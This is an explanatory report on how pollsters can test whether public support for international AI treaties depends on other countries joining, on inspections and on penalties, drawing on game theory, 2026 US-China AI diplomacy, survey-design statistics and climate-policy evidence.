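# Reciprocity, Verification and Enforcement as Conditions of Public Support for Binding AI Limits

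## What the three conditions are and why they might matter

Opinion researchers in several countries have asked people whether governments should agree on limits to artificial intelligence, and majorities often say yes. Their answers are hard to interpret because a question like "Do you support a treaty limiting AI?" leaves out what rival countries do, who checks compliance, and what happens to a government that cheats. One person who says yes may picture every major power under the same rule, with inspectors in the data centres, while another may want the rule even if no other country adopts it. A plain poll counts both as the same answer, and the difference shows only when a legislature considers a real treaty and opponents argue that the other side will cheat. Researchers therefore add the missing details to the question, usually assigning them to respondents at random, and see whether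 support holds.

### The terms

A binding limit is a rule, usually in a treaty, that obliges a state to restrict the development or use of some AI systems. Governments have agreed to very few such limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, points out that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The proposals it reviews are far more concrete, and most set a computation threshold, so that the rule applies once training a model takes more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The proposed thresholds vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times higher than the strictest of these.

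They also disagree about what should happen above the line. Bilge's draft treaty has a higher threshold, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, beyond which it bans development outright. Scholefield and colleagues would instead have an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits, with authority to pause development where the risks are unacceptable. (A respondent who agrees to "a treaty limiting AI" could have any of these in mind, or nothing so definite.)

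Unilateral restraint means that one country limits itself whatever others do. A pollster might ask: "Should the United States stop training AI systems above a set size even if no other country does?" The three conditions are things people may want before they accept a limit:

- A reciprocity condition requires other countries, above all rivals, to accept and keep the same limit. "Would you still support this limit if China refused to accept it?"
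- A verification condition requires some way to check compliance, for example inspection or monitoring. "Would you still support this limit if nobody could tell whether other countries were keeping it?"
- An enforcement condition requires a penalty for a country that breaks the limit. "Would you still support this limit if a country that broke it faced no penalty?"

A conditional supporter backs a limit when the stated condition holds but not when it fails. Someone who prefers a treaty with inspectors but would also accept it without them is not a conditional supporter.

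The conditions overlap. Reciprocity requires a country both to accept a limit and to keep it, and a signature shows only that the country has accepted. People who ask for verification may want inspections only as a way to know that China is keeping its word. Penalties depend on verification because countries can't punish a violation they haven't detected. So if support rises when a pollster adds inspectors to a treaty, part of the rise may reflect a desire for reciprocity.

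### Why a condition might change an answer

One reason is fairness. A person may think it wrong for American companies to bear a cost that comparable foreign companies escape, even if the limit would work without covering the foreign ones.

Effectiveness is a separate concern, because a limit that rivals ignore does not remove the risk. If people fear an AI system escaping human control, it matters little which country's data centre it escapes from. Scholefield and colleagues report two versions of this argument among the researchers they review: AI harms cross borders, and competition between states can lead each to neglect safety.

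A country that stops developing AI while a rival continues also loses economic and military power relative to that rival, even if the rival's AI never malfunctions.

Concerns about effectiveness and relative position often support the same choice. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates this with a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose the US government is close to building such a system and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. China's project would end either in loss of control or in decisive Chinese military superiority, which the US government considers equally bad. Restraint then carries a 20% chance of disaster and building carries 10%, so a government that puts its own survival first will build. A voter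 with the same beliefs would reject unilateral restraint but accept a joint limit that lowered the 20% risk to well below 10%. The example doesn't show which disaster the voter has in mind, and neither would a poll with questions only about China.

The reasons do come apart if the question names other countries. Suppose an American hears that one particular country has refused to join:

| Country that refuses | If fairness matters | If effectiveness matters | If relative position matters |
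|---|---|---|---|
| China | Support falls | Support falls | Support falls |
| A close ally with leading AI companies | Support falls | Support falls | Little change |
| A close ally with a small AI industry | Support falls | Little change | Little change |

China is the obvious country to name in an American survey, but it is the only case where every column has the same prediction. A large drop in support when China refuses is therefore good evidence that reciprocity matters to people, but it does almost nothing to explain why.

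The kind of limit should matter too. Someone concerned with effectiveness has no reason to wait for China before supporting a rule about a domestic harm, such as a rule on chatbots for children, but someone worried about relative position might still object if the rule slowed the national industry. Attitudes to penalties should also differ. A person motivated by fairness may want a cheat punished even if the punishment deters nobody. A person concerned with effectiveness would want a penalty only if it stopped violations, and a fine would not help someone worried about relative position if the cheat kept a more powerful AI. These predictions assume that each person has only one of these concerns, but most people probably have a mixture.

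### Two countries that can restrain or race

A payoff table helps show what verification and penalties each add. Countries A and B each choose between restraint and racing. The payoffs, from Katzke and Futerman, are in arbitrary units, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 10 by restraining and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. B faces the same payoffs, so each country does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game (Katzke and Futerman call it a "trust dilemma"). It has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a race. Both countries prefer joint restraint, and each will race only if it expects the other to.

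If both 2s are changed to 12, racing alone yields more than joint restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B restrains, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by restraining.

Verification helps in the assurance game because the only obstacle there is doubt. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above 1/9, about 11%. Inspections that raised A's confidence from 5% to 20% would be very poor, but they would be enough to change A's choice. Katzke and Futerman conclude more generally that verification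 of a superintelligence treaty could be far from perfect and still work.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If the payoff were 9, this would still be an assurance game, but A would restrain itself only if it thought B was more likely than not to do the same. Katzke and Futerman defend a low payoff by arguing that the winner would risk war with its rivals, loss of control of the system, and a concentration of power that could end democracy at home. Someone who expects an American victory to be safe and lasting might set the payoff at 12, and the game would no longer be an assurance game. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties seems to stem from different estimates of this payoff.

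In the prisoner's dilemma, verification alone does not help. Even if A is certain that B is complying, A gets 12 from racing and only 10 from restraint. There has to be a penalty as well, and how large it must be depends on the chance of getting caught. With certain detection, any penalty above 2 makes restraint the better choice. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to be above 8. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states can make promises strong enough to change the payoffs when survival is at stake, and the same doubt applies to ordinary penalties such as trade sanctions. They think a superintelligence treaty would hardly need enforcement, because they see the game as an assurance game. They contrast their view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who argued in *TIME* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

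The table simplifies by describing a single choice. If countries choose again every year, A can punish B's cheating by going back to racing. Verification then helps even in a prisoner's dilemma, because A has to see the cheating to respond to it. But this works only if A's response still matters a year later, and the usual case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.

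Inspection also poses a security risk, which the table leaves out. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Some people may support inspections in China but oppose them in their own country.

Applied to public opinion, the model implies several kinds of respondent. A person who sees an assurance game should care a lot about reciprocity and verification and fairly little about penalties. A person who sees a prisoner's dilemma should also want penalties, or reject the treaty as hopeless. A person who thinks a domestic AI project is so dangerous that joining the race is worse than losing it (a payoff above 1 where the table has 0 for A) should support unilateral restraint without conditions. The table leaves out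 fairness, because the payoffs record what each country gets and not whether the burdens are equal.

### The dispute of September 2026

These questions entered American politics in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman also slowed development at OpenAI and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." President Trump played down the need to slow at all, making the argument from relative position in the words "Whoever wins with AI wins." Later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for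 communicating about AI incidents.

The U.S.-China channel for AI incidents does not limit AI. In nearly identical statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. (The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents the channel was for or what notice each side would have to give the other. Nearly two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public materials still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what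 either government should do after an alert. The dialogue covers the testing of advanced models before release, but according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it includes no commitment to slow AI development.

A pledge from the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, comes closer to a limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge restricts a use of AI and applies to both countries, so it is reciprocal at least as a promise. But in that account Bessent named no means of checking the promise and no penalty for breaking it, and he said that American labs needed to keep their lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI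 Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Neither the channel nor the pledge is a binding limit on AI development that the public could judge, so a pollster who wants to know what people would accept has to invent a treaty and spell out its terms.

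## How to test whether support is conditional

Researchers use four main designs to test whether support for a hypothetical treaty depends on its conditions. A single question with the condition built in is the cheapest but provides the weakest evidence. A baseline question with a follow-up provides stronger evidence, and a split sample provides stronger evidence still. A conjoint experiment can test several conditions at once but takes the most planning. In the examples here, the treaty bans training AI systems above a set size, and the condition is usually that China accepts the same ban.

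### One question with the condition built in

The simplest approach is to ask, "Would you support a treaty banning the training of AI systems above a set size if China accepted the same ban?" Suppose 70% say yes. If governments are about to sign exactly that treaty, this single question gives the most relevant figure. But it has no baseline, so it doesn't show that China's acceptance matters to anyone. Just as many people might have said yes without the last six words.

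A test of whether support is conditional needs its own baseline, because another organisation's poll may differ in more than the condition being tested. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research, shortly after the polling company YouGov found 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities had added a short opposing view from other technology leaders, and thought its more neutral wording might explain the gap. But it had also written that "some" technology leaders backed the pause, where one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000, and it had recruited people from a different online panel. One of YouGov's own versions included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support. The two polls differ in too many ways to show which difference caused the gap of 7 to 10 points.

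### A baseline question, then "What if China did not join?"

A pollster can ask everyone, "Would you support or oppose a treaty banning the training of AI systems above a set size?" and then, "What if China did not join? Would you support or oppose the treaty then?" This adds only one question to the survey. Because each person answers both questions, the pollster can count the people who switch and measure the change in support very precisely. If 22% of 1,000 people switch from support to opposition and 2% switch the other way, support falls by 20 points, with a margin of error under 3 points.

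Respondents remember their first answer when they hear the follow-up question, which biases their second. Some will stick to their yes to avoid looking inconsistent, which makes the condition seem less important than it is. Others will take the follow-up as a hint that China's absence ought to matter and change their answer to fit. These errors work in opposite directions, and the results don't show which is larger.

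Pollsters can also bias the result by asking the follow-up question only of people who first said yes. Measured support then cannot rise, whatever the follow-up contains, because the poll misses anyone who would have switched from no to yes.

### A split sample

In a split-sample survey, each person sees one randomly chosen version of a question. Half the sample might read, "Would you support a treaty banning the training of AI systems above a set size, if China accepted the same ban?" The other half would read the same question with the ending "even if China refused to accept the same ban?" Because nobody sees both versions, nobody is trying to stay consistent with an earlier answer. The two groups differ only by chance, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling error comes from the wording. The interview is no longer than it would be with a single question, but only half the sample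 answers each version, and the most common problem is a sample too small to detect the effect.

How small is too small? Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares who support the treaty in the two groups, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of people in them. The estimated effect of the condition is

*d* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

and its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth through sampling alone, is

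SE(*d*) = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

With 1,000 people split into two equal groups and support near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 6 points.

A survey with a 6-point margin of error will miss a true 6-point effect about half the time, because the estimate will come out below 6 points and the pollster will report no significant difference. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For that, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The standard error here is 3.2 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 3.2, or about 9 points.

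Real surveys are somewhat less precise than this, because pollsters weight answers to match the population, which adds noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,330 US adults, had a design effect of 1.68, meaning that weighting and other features of the design multiplied the variance of its estimates by 1.68. Standard errors therefore grew by the square root of 1.68, or about 1.3. With the same design effect, the 6-point margin becomes 8 points and the minimum detectable effect rises from 9 points to between 11 and 12.

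Inattentive respondents also make effects look smaller. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, and about 39% failed a question that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. The check was demanding, but a person who skims past "even if China refused" is in effect answering a question without that condition. If 40% of people did that, a true drop of 20 points would show up as 12.

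A strict baseline question doesn't mention China, so people fill the gap with their own assumptions. Someone who already assumes China will refuse has no reason to change their answer when told that it has. A careful pollster would therefore use three versions of the question, in which China accepts, China refuses, or China isn't mentioned. The difference in support between the first two measures the full effect of China's decision, and support in the third suggests what people had been assuming. With three groups of 333 people, the minimum detectable effect between any two is about 11 points.

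### Whether two conditions reinforce each other

Inspectors may raise support for an AI treaty a lot if China has signed but hardly at all if it hasn't, since there would be no Chinese promise to check. This is called an interaction. To test for it, a pollster needs four groups of respondents, each asked about a different version of the treaty, with or without China and with or without inspectors. The interaction is the effect of inspectors on support when China is in, minus their effect when China is out.

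That estimate is a difference between two differences, so it combines the sampling error of four small groups. With 250 people in each group, its standard error is √(4 × 0.25/250) = 0.063, or 6.3 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 18 points. A study with the same 1,000 people could detect a 9-point effect of a single condition.

Interactions also tend to be smaller than the effects they modify. Gelman takes half the size as a reasonable default. On that assumption a survey with 80% power to find the average effect of inspectors has only 10% power to find the interaction, and getting back to 80% takes 16 times the sample, or about 16,000 people instead of 1,000. The 10% of surveys that do find something "significant" will on average overstate it more than threefold. (This is why a surprising interaction in an ordinary poll deserves so little trust.)

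The figure of 16 depends on that default. Suppose inspectors add 18 points to support when China takes part and nothing when it doesn't. Their average effect is 9 points and the interaction is 18, so 1,000 people are enough to detect both. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out that a complete disappearance like this is easier to detect than a partial reduction. If a pollster needed 1,000 people in two groups to detect the effect of inspectors with China taking part, showing that the effect is 70% smaller without China would take four groups, each four times as large, or 8,000 people in all.

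### What "only if" requires

Suppose a split sample finds 70% support when China accepts the ban and 50% when China refuses. It is natural to conclude that 20% of people support the treaty only if China accepts. But the split sample never shows how one person would answer both versions, and very different populations could produce the same two percentages:

| Kind of person | Fewest conditional supporters | Most conditional supporters |
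|---|---|---|
| Supports the treaty either way | 50% | 20% |
| Supports it only if China accepts | 20% | 50% |
| Supports it only if China refuses | 0% | 30% |
| Opposes it either way | 30% | 0% |

The first two rows add up to 70% in both columns, and the first and third add up to 50%. The share of conditional supporters could be anything from 20% to 50%. In general, if *p*₁ is support with the condition and *p*₂ is support without it, the share is at least *p*₁ − *p*₂ and at most the smaller of *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂ (here 70% and 50%). Sampling error widens the range at both ends.

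The figure is exactly 20% only if nobody withdraws support because of the condition. This is probably close to true for Chinese participation, though a few people may distrust any deal with China and prefer one among allies. The assumption is riskier for inspections, because some people who would accept the limit alone could reject it if it brought foreign inspectors into American data centres. Inspections might then have a small average effect even if many people support the limit only with them and many others only without them.

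A follow-up question can narrow the range, since it records both answers from the same person. A sensible compromise is to ask half the sample first about the version in which China accepts and the other half about the version in which it refuses, then give everyone the other version. The first answers form a split sample, and the second answers show who switches. If the net change from switching is much smaller than the difference between the two halves' first answers, people are probably trying to look consistent.

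The size of a drop in support doesn't determine whether the treaty loses its majority. A fall from 80% to 60% means at least 20% of people are conditional supporters, but it leaves a comfortable majority. A fall from 54% to 46% is less than half as large but eliminates the majority. A pollster can also find a clear drop and remain unsure whether a majority still supports the treaty. With 500 people in a group, the margin of error on that group's percentage is about 4 points, so if 50% support the treaty when China refuses, true support could be a narrow majority or a narrow minority.

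### A conjoint experiment

A conjoint experiment describes whole treaties and varies several features at random. One task might look like this:

| | Treaty 1 | Treaty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | The US, its allies and China | The US and its allies, but not China |
| Checks | None | International inspectors visit data centres |
| Penalty for breaking the limit | None | Trade sanctions |

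The pollster shows each respondent several pairs of treaties and asks which treaty in each pair they prefer and how strongly they support or oppose each one. The analyst learns little from any one answer because the treaties differ in three ways at once, but across thousands of answers the features occur in every combination, so the analyst can separate their effects. Respondents are also less able to guess which feature interests the researcher. The drawbacks are a longer interview, more programming, and a harder task for the respondent.

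Apart from a large AI conjoint by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, which bears on penalties, the best model for the design is Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, which they fielded in December 2025. Their proposals had three features with two options each. A rule aimed either at people's safety or at technological innovation, either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it applied either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. (None of the features is a reciprocity condition. "International" doesn't tell anyone whether a rival has joined.)

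Researchers summarise such data in two ways. A marginal mean is the average result for all proposals that contain a given feature:

MM(feature) = average of *Y* over all proposals with that feature

where *Y* is 1 if the person chose the proposal and 0 if not, or else the rating the person gave it. The average marginal component effect, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced, compares two options of the same feature. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a proposal when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In a fully randomised design it is simply one marginal mean minus the other.

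Lundgren and Tallberg found that aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. When people must choose one of two proposals, the overall choice rate is always 50%, so the marginal means must be about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation. These averages include the roughly 43% of randomly drawn pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not decide the choice. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time. A conjoint effect therefore understates how well a feature would do in a direct choice against its opposite.

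Marginal means are safer for comparing groups. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats support a treaty that China has joined, but only 30% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats support it without China. China's joining raises support by 30 points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Republicans like the joint treaty more, when both groups like it equally. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this kind of misreading in published work. They showed that the analyst's choice of reference option can change the size or even the sign of the apparent difference between groups.

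Repeated tasks also make interactions easier to detect. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, the standard errors for pairs of features were 0.7 to 0.8 points, so they could have detected interactions of little more than 2 points. They found no statistically significant interactions in their main test. With 1,000 people doing the same nine tasks, the minimum detectable effect would be roughly 8 points, compared with 18 for the four-group split sample (though these are points of choice rate, not of support).

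This design is more precise, but a forced choice can't show that someone rejects both treaties. A person who would never accept a limit without China still has to pick one when neither treaty includes China, and that pick is recorded as a choice in favour. Ratings can show this rejection. Lundgren and Tallberg asked for them on a scale from 1 to 7, and even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint of 4, so they concluded that support for regulation does not depend on a specific design. This seems right for the average respondent, but an average above 4 can include many people who rated those proposals 2 or 3. To count conditional supporters, an analyst would need the share of people who rated each combination of features above 4, and the bounds from the previous example would still apply.

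### Why a positive average effect is not a majority

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that an average marginal component effect can point in the opposite direction from what most people want. For example, suppose treaties differ only in whether they have inspectors and penalties, and each option comes up half the time. 40% of the public want penalties above all else. The other 60% want inspectors above all else and, when two treaties are the same on inspectors, prefer the one without penalties.

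The 40% choose the treaty with penalties whenever the two treaties differ on them, which is half of all contests. In the other half, a treaty with penalties wins half the time, so it wins 75% of the time overall. For the 60%, penalties affect the choice only when the treaties are the same on inspectors and differ on penalties, which is a quarter of all contests. They reject the treaty with penalties in that quarter and choose it half the time in the rest, so it wins 37.5% of the time overall.

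| Group | Choice rate with penalties | Choice rate without penalties | Effect of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% who put penalties first | 75% | 25% | +50 points |
| 60% who put inspectors first | 37.5% | 62.5% | −25 points |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 47.5% | +5 points |

Penalties have a positive average effect and a marginal mean above 50%, yet a vote to add them to any given treaty would fail 60 to 40. The average gives extra weight to people who feel strongly. That is reasonable for predicting how a whole treaty would do against a rival treaty, but it doesn't show whether most people want penalties. A split sample, or a direct question about adding penalties, would be better for that.

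### Unrealistic combinations and tired respondents

Full randomisation also produces treaties that make no sense. In the example task, one treaty in four would impose sanctions for violations that nobody checks for. People may dismiss such a treaty or assume that some kind of checking exists, and either reaction biases the estimated effect of penalties. The researcher can exclude the combination, but can then measure the effect of penalties only among treaties with inspectors, and must account for this in the analysis. Average effects always depend on which combinations people saw. If inspectors matter only when China joins, and China joins in half the treaties shown, the estimated average effect of inspectors will be about half their effect in a treaty that China joins.

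The order of proposals and tasks can also affect answers. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people chose the proposal in the first position 55.8% of the time, but this did not bias the results because every feature appeared equally often in both positions. Shifts in answers over the course of the interview are harder to deal with. The preference for government over company rules was 3 to 4 points stronger in later blocks of tasks than in the first, and the preference for international rules was about 3 points stronger in the last block. Lundgren and Tallberg shuffled the blocks, which keeps these shifts from distorting comparisons between workplace, police and military AI. But the overall average still mixes first impressions with answers given after practice.

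### Faults of wording

No design can rescue a badly written question. The AI Policy Institute, a US nonprofit that polls on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and published every question, so its survey supplies real examples of several common faults. The wordings come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). A pollster writing about an AI treaty should check for these:

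- Two conditions in one question. "Would you support the treaty if China joined and inspectors could check compliance?" measures the pair, and nobody can divide the answer between them. One of the Institute's items stated that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and also that Congress should make sure it is addressed. 84% agreed, but a person who accepted only one of the claims had no way to show it.
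- Compliance assumed as fact. "Would you support a treaty under which all countries stop training larger systems?" tells people that everyone obeys, so verification and penalties have nothing left to do. The opposite assumption also occurs. The Institute asked about shared international safety standards, with arguments for and against, and the case against had China developing AI "without restrictions" in the meantime. Support was 55% and opposition 26%. Everyone read the same text, so these figures can't show how much the line about China mattered.
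- Missing alternatives. People who choose a ban over no rules at all may want rules more than they want a ban.
- Vague "limits". The word covers anything from age checks for chatbots to a ban on training. In the Institute's survey 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and its own report, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), acknowledges that the item named no mechanism. The report lists some very different ones, among them control over computing hardware, withdrawing access to a model, and cutting the power to a data centre. A better question names what the limit covers, where the threshold lies and which countries it binds.

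Missing alternatives can change a result completely. The Institute offered people a choice between two policies, and kept the description of the ban the same, or nearly so, while changing what stood against it:

| Policy | Alternative on offer | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new data centres in the respondent's community | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
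| Ban on new data centres in the respondent's community | Data centres with AI standards ("guardrails") | 38% | 47% |
| Temporary ban on building more powerful AI | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on building more powerful AI | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for the local data-centre ban fell by 19 points once standards were an option, and support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points. By the bounds above, at least 19% of voters would choose the data-centre ban over unregulated data centres but not over regulated ones. The true figure is probably close to 19%, because few people seem likely to want a ban only when the alternative is well regulated. A poll that offers an AI treaty or nothing has the same weakness, since some of the treaty's supporters might prefer domestic safety standards if the pollster mentioned them.

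The 19-point effect is little help in identifying which standards people care about. The regulated option combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules and protection against extreme risks with help for workers who lose their jobs, and some respondents may have cared more about retraining than safety. The Institute used split samples for several topics, but its published results show no separate groups for the data-centre questions. If the same people answered both questions, the second was a follow-up to the first, and some of the change may have come from respondents noticing what was different. Weighting also raised the survey's margin of error to 4.2 points, from the 3.1 that the simple formula gives for a sample that size. A 19-point effect would still be distinguishable from sampling error, but an effect of 5 or 6 points might not be.

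The Institute also did not ask about data centres without naming an alternative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) provides an approximate baseline, reporting that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed that June and July opposed a data centre near their home. That is closer to the 57% than to the 38%, which is consistent with people picturing an unregulated data centre unless told otherwise. But the two surveys covered different populations, and opposing a data centre is not quite the same as choosing to ban it.

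The AI Policy Institute wrote in its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), that a data centre with safeguards draws "majority support". When the alternative was a ban, support was 47%. The larger figure in the survey, 73%, comes from a third question that offered only data centres with standards or data centres without them, so anyone who wanted no data centre had to pick one or answer "not sure".

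## Does support depend on what other countries do? Evidence from climate and investment

Researchers tested whether public support depends on reciprocity in climate policy long before anyone asked about AI treaties. Politicians had assumed that voters would insist on it. In 1997 the US Senate resolved that the country should sign no agreement on greenhouse gases unless developing countries also accepted commitments, and President George W. Bush later attacked the Kyoto Protocol partly because it required too little of them. But most voters did not make their support for climate policy conditional on what other countries did. On foreign investment, people reacted strongly to how other countries behaved. None of this evidence is about AI, and how much of it applies depends on why the climate and investment results differ.

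### Intrinsic and extrinsic reciprocity

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, distinguish two ways of responding to a country that won't cooperate. In intrinsic reciprocity, a country responds on the same issue, cutting its emissions if and only if others cut theirs. In extrinsic reciprocity, it responds on a different issue, such as by restricting trade with a polluter or shaming it at the United Nations. If China broke an AI treaty, the United States could respond intrinsically by resuming training of larger models, or extrinsically by imposing trade sanctions.

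A person who wants intrinsic reciprocity is a conditional supporter. Tingley and Tomz also allow for the opposite reaction, counterbalancing, which means doing more when others do less, and vice versa.

They began with existing polls. In 2009 the German Marshall Fund, a foundation that studies transatlantic relations, asked people in the US and 12 European countries whether their country should do as much as possible about climate change even if others do less, or only as much as others. On average 79% chose the first, ranging from 61% in Turkey to 92% in Portugal. The World Bank polled 16 countries before the Copenhagen climate summit that December. It asked whether the respondent's country should commit to limiting emissions if other countries reached an agreement, and whether it would have a responsibility to act if they did not. Eighty-six percent said yes to both questions, and only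 8% wanted action solely as part of an agreement. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues asked Americans a similar question nine times between 2002 and 2013, and one of the answer options named China, India and Brazil among the countries that would also have to act.

The American results from the three sources look like this:

| Poll | Act whatever others do | Act only if others do | Never act | Act only if others don't |
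|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Marshall Fund | 76% | 24% | Not offered | Not offered |
| World Bank | 73% | 12% | 13% | 3% |
| Leiserowitz and colleagues (average) | 80% | 13% | 7% | Not offered |

The 24% is probably too high. That question had no answer for people who wanted to do nothing, and "only as much as other countries do" was the closest thing to it. In the World Bank poll, the conditional supporters and the people who would never act add up to 25%, almost the same figure. So the true share of conditional supporters was probably nearer to one American in eight. (The World Bank's wording has its own fault, because agreeing to a "responsibility" to take unspecified "steps" is easier than agreeing to limit emissions.)

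These questions didn't state a cost either. To check whether people were assuming that action would be free, Tingley and Tomz looked separately at the 60% of World Bank respondents who thought energy prices would have to rise. In every country, this group supported unconditional action at least as often as other respondents did. That is mildly reassuring, but people who accept that prices must rise may be the ones most worried about the climate.

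For more detail, the researchers recruited 708 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked what the US should do in five situations, ranging from most other countries using much more fossil fuel to most using much less. They scored answers from −100 (the US should use much more) to +100 (much less). The average was 53 when other countries kept their use steady, 64 when they made small cuts, and above 70 when they made large ones. But the average did not fall when other countries increased their use. When others went from steady use to a small increase, 7% of respondents wanted less restraint from the US and 9% wanted more, so the two reactions roughly cancelled out.

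Across all five situations, 55% of respondents never changed their answer, 23% consistently followed other countries and 5% consistently counterbalanced them. Most of the others had mixed patterns, often wanting larger American cuts both when other countries improved and when they got worse. Some of the 55% may have kept the same answer just to look consistent. The sample leaned heavily Democratic, but consistent followers were, if anything, more common among Republicans (28%) than Democrats (21%).

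The same survey included a split sample on extrinsic reciprocity. Everyone read about a country that had gone back on its word and greatly increased its use of fossil fuels. In one version the country had only said it would cut its use, and in the other it had signed a treaty promising to. People then ticked every response they wanted from the US:

| American response | Country had only said it would cut | Country had signed a treaty |
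|---|---|---|
| Use more fossil fuels | 3% | 2% |
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade | 37% | 51% |
| Take military action | 2% | 3% |
| Do nothing | 19% | 11% |

Few respondents wanted to copy the polluter, but many wanted to punish it. The treaty raised support for cutting off trade by 14 points (95% confidence interval: 7 to 21). However, it is easy to support this in a survey, and respondents were told that the country traded heavily with the US but not how much losing that trade would cost.

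### How firm is support for acting alone?

*Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action* (Takemura 2015) describes a survey by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, political scientists at ETH Zurich, of about 1,200 people each in the US and India. The survey tested two kinds of reciprocal policy, one that depended on other countries adopting it too and one that punished countries for failing to make equal commitments. Most people rated these no differently from policies that did not depend on what other countries did.

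Bernauer and Gampfer also tested whether an argument against acting alone would reduce support for it. Some Americans read that, according to many experts, the US could not solve global warming by itself because it produced only a fifth of carbon emissions. Support for unilateral action fell from 72% to 60%. In India, a similar message reduced support from 60% to 58%, a difference well within sampling error. Bernauer concluded that most people want their government to act no matter what others do, and the 60% support in the US is consistent with that. But US support fell 12 points after people read a single argument about effectiveness, and the same drop would have left a policy that started at 55% without a majority.

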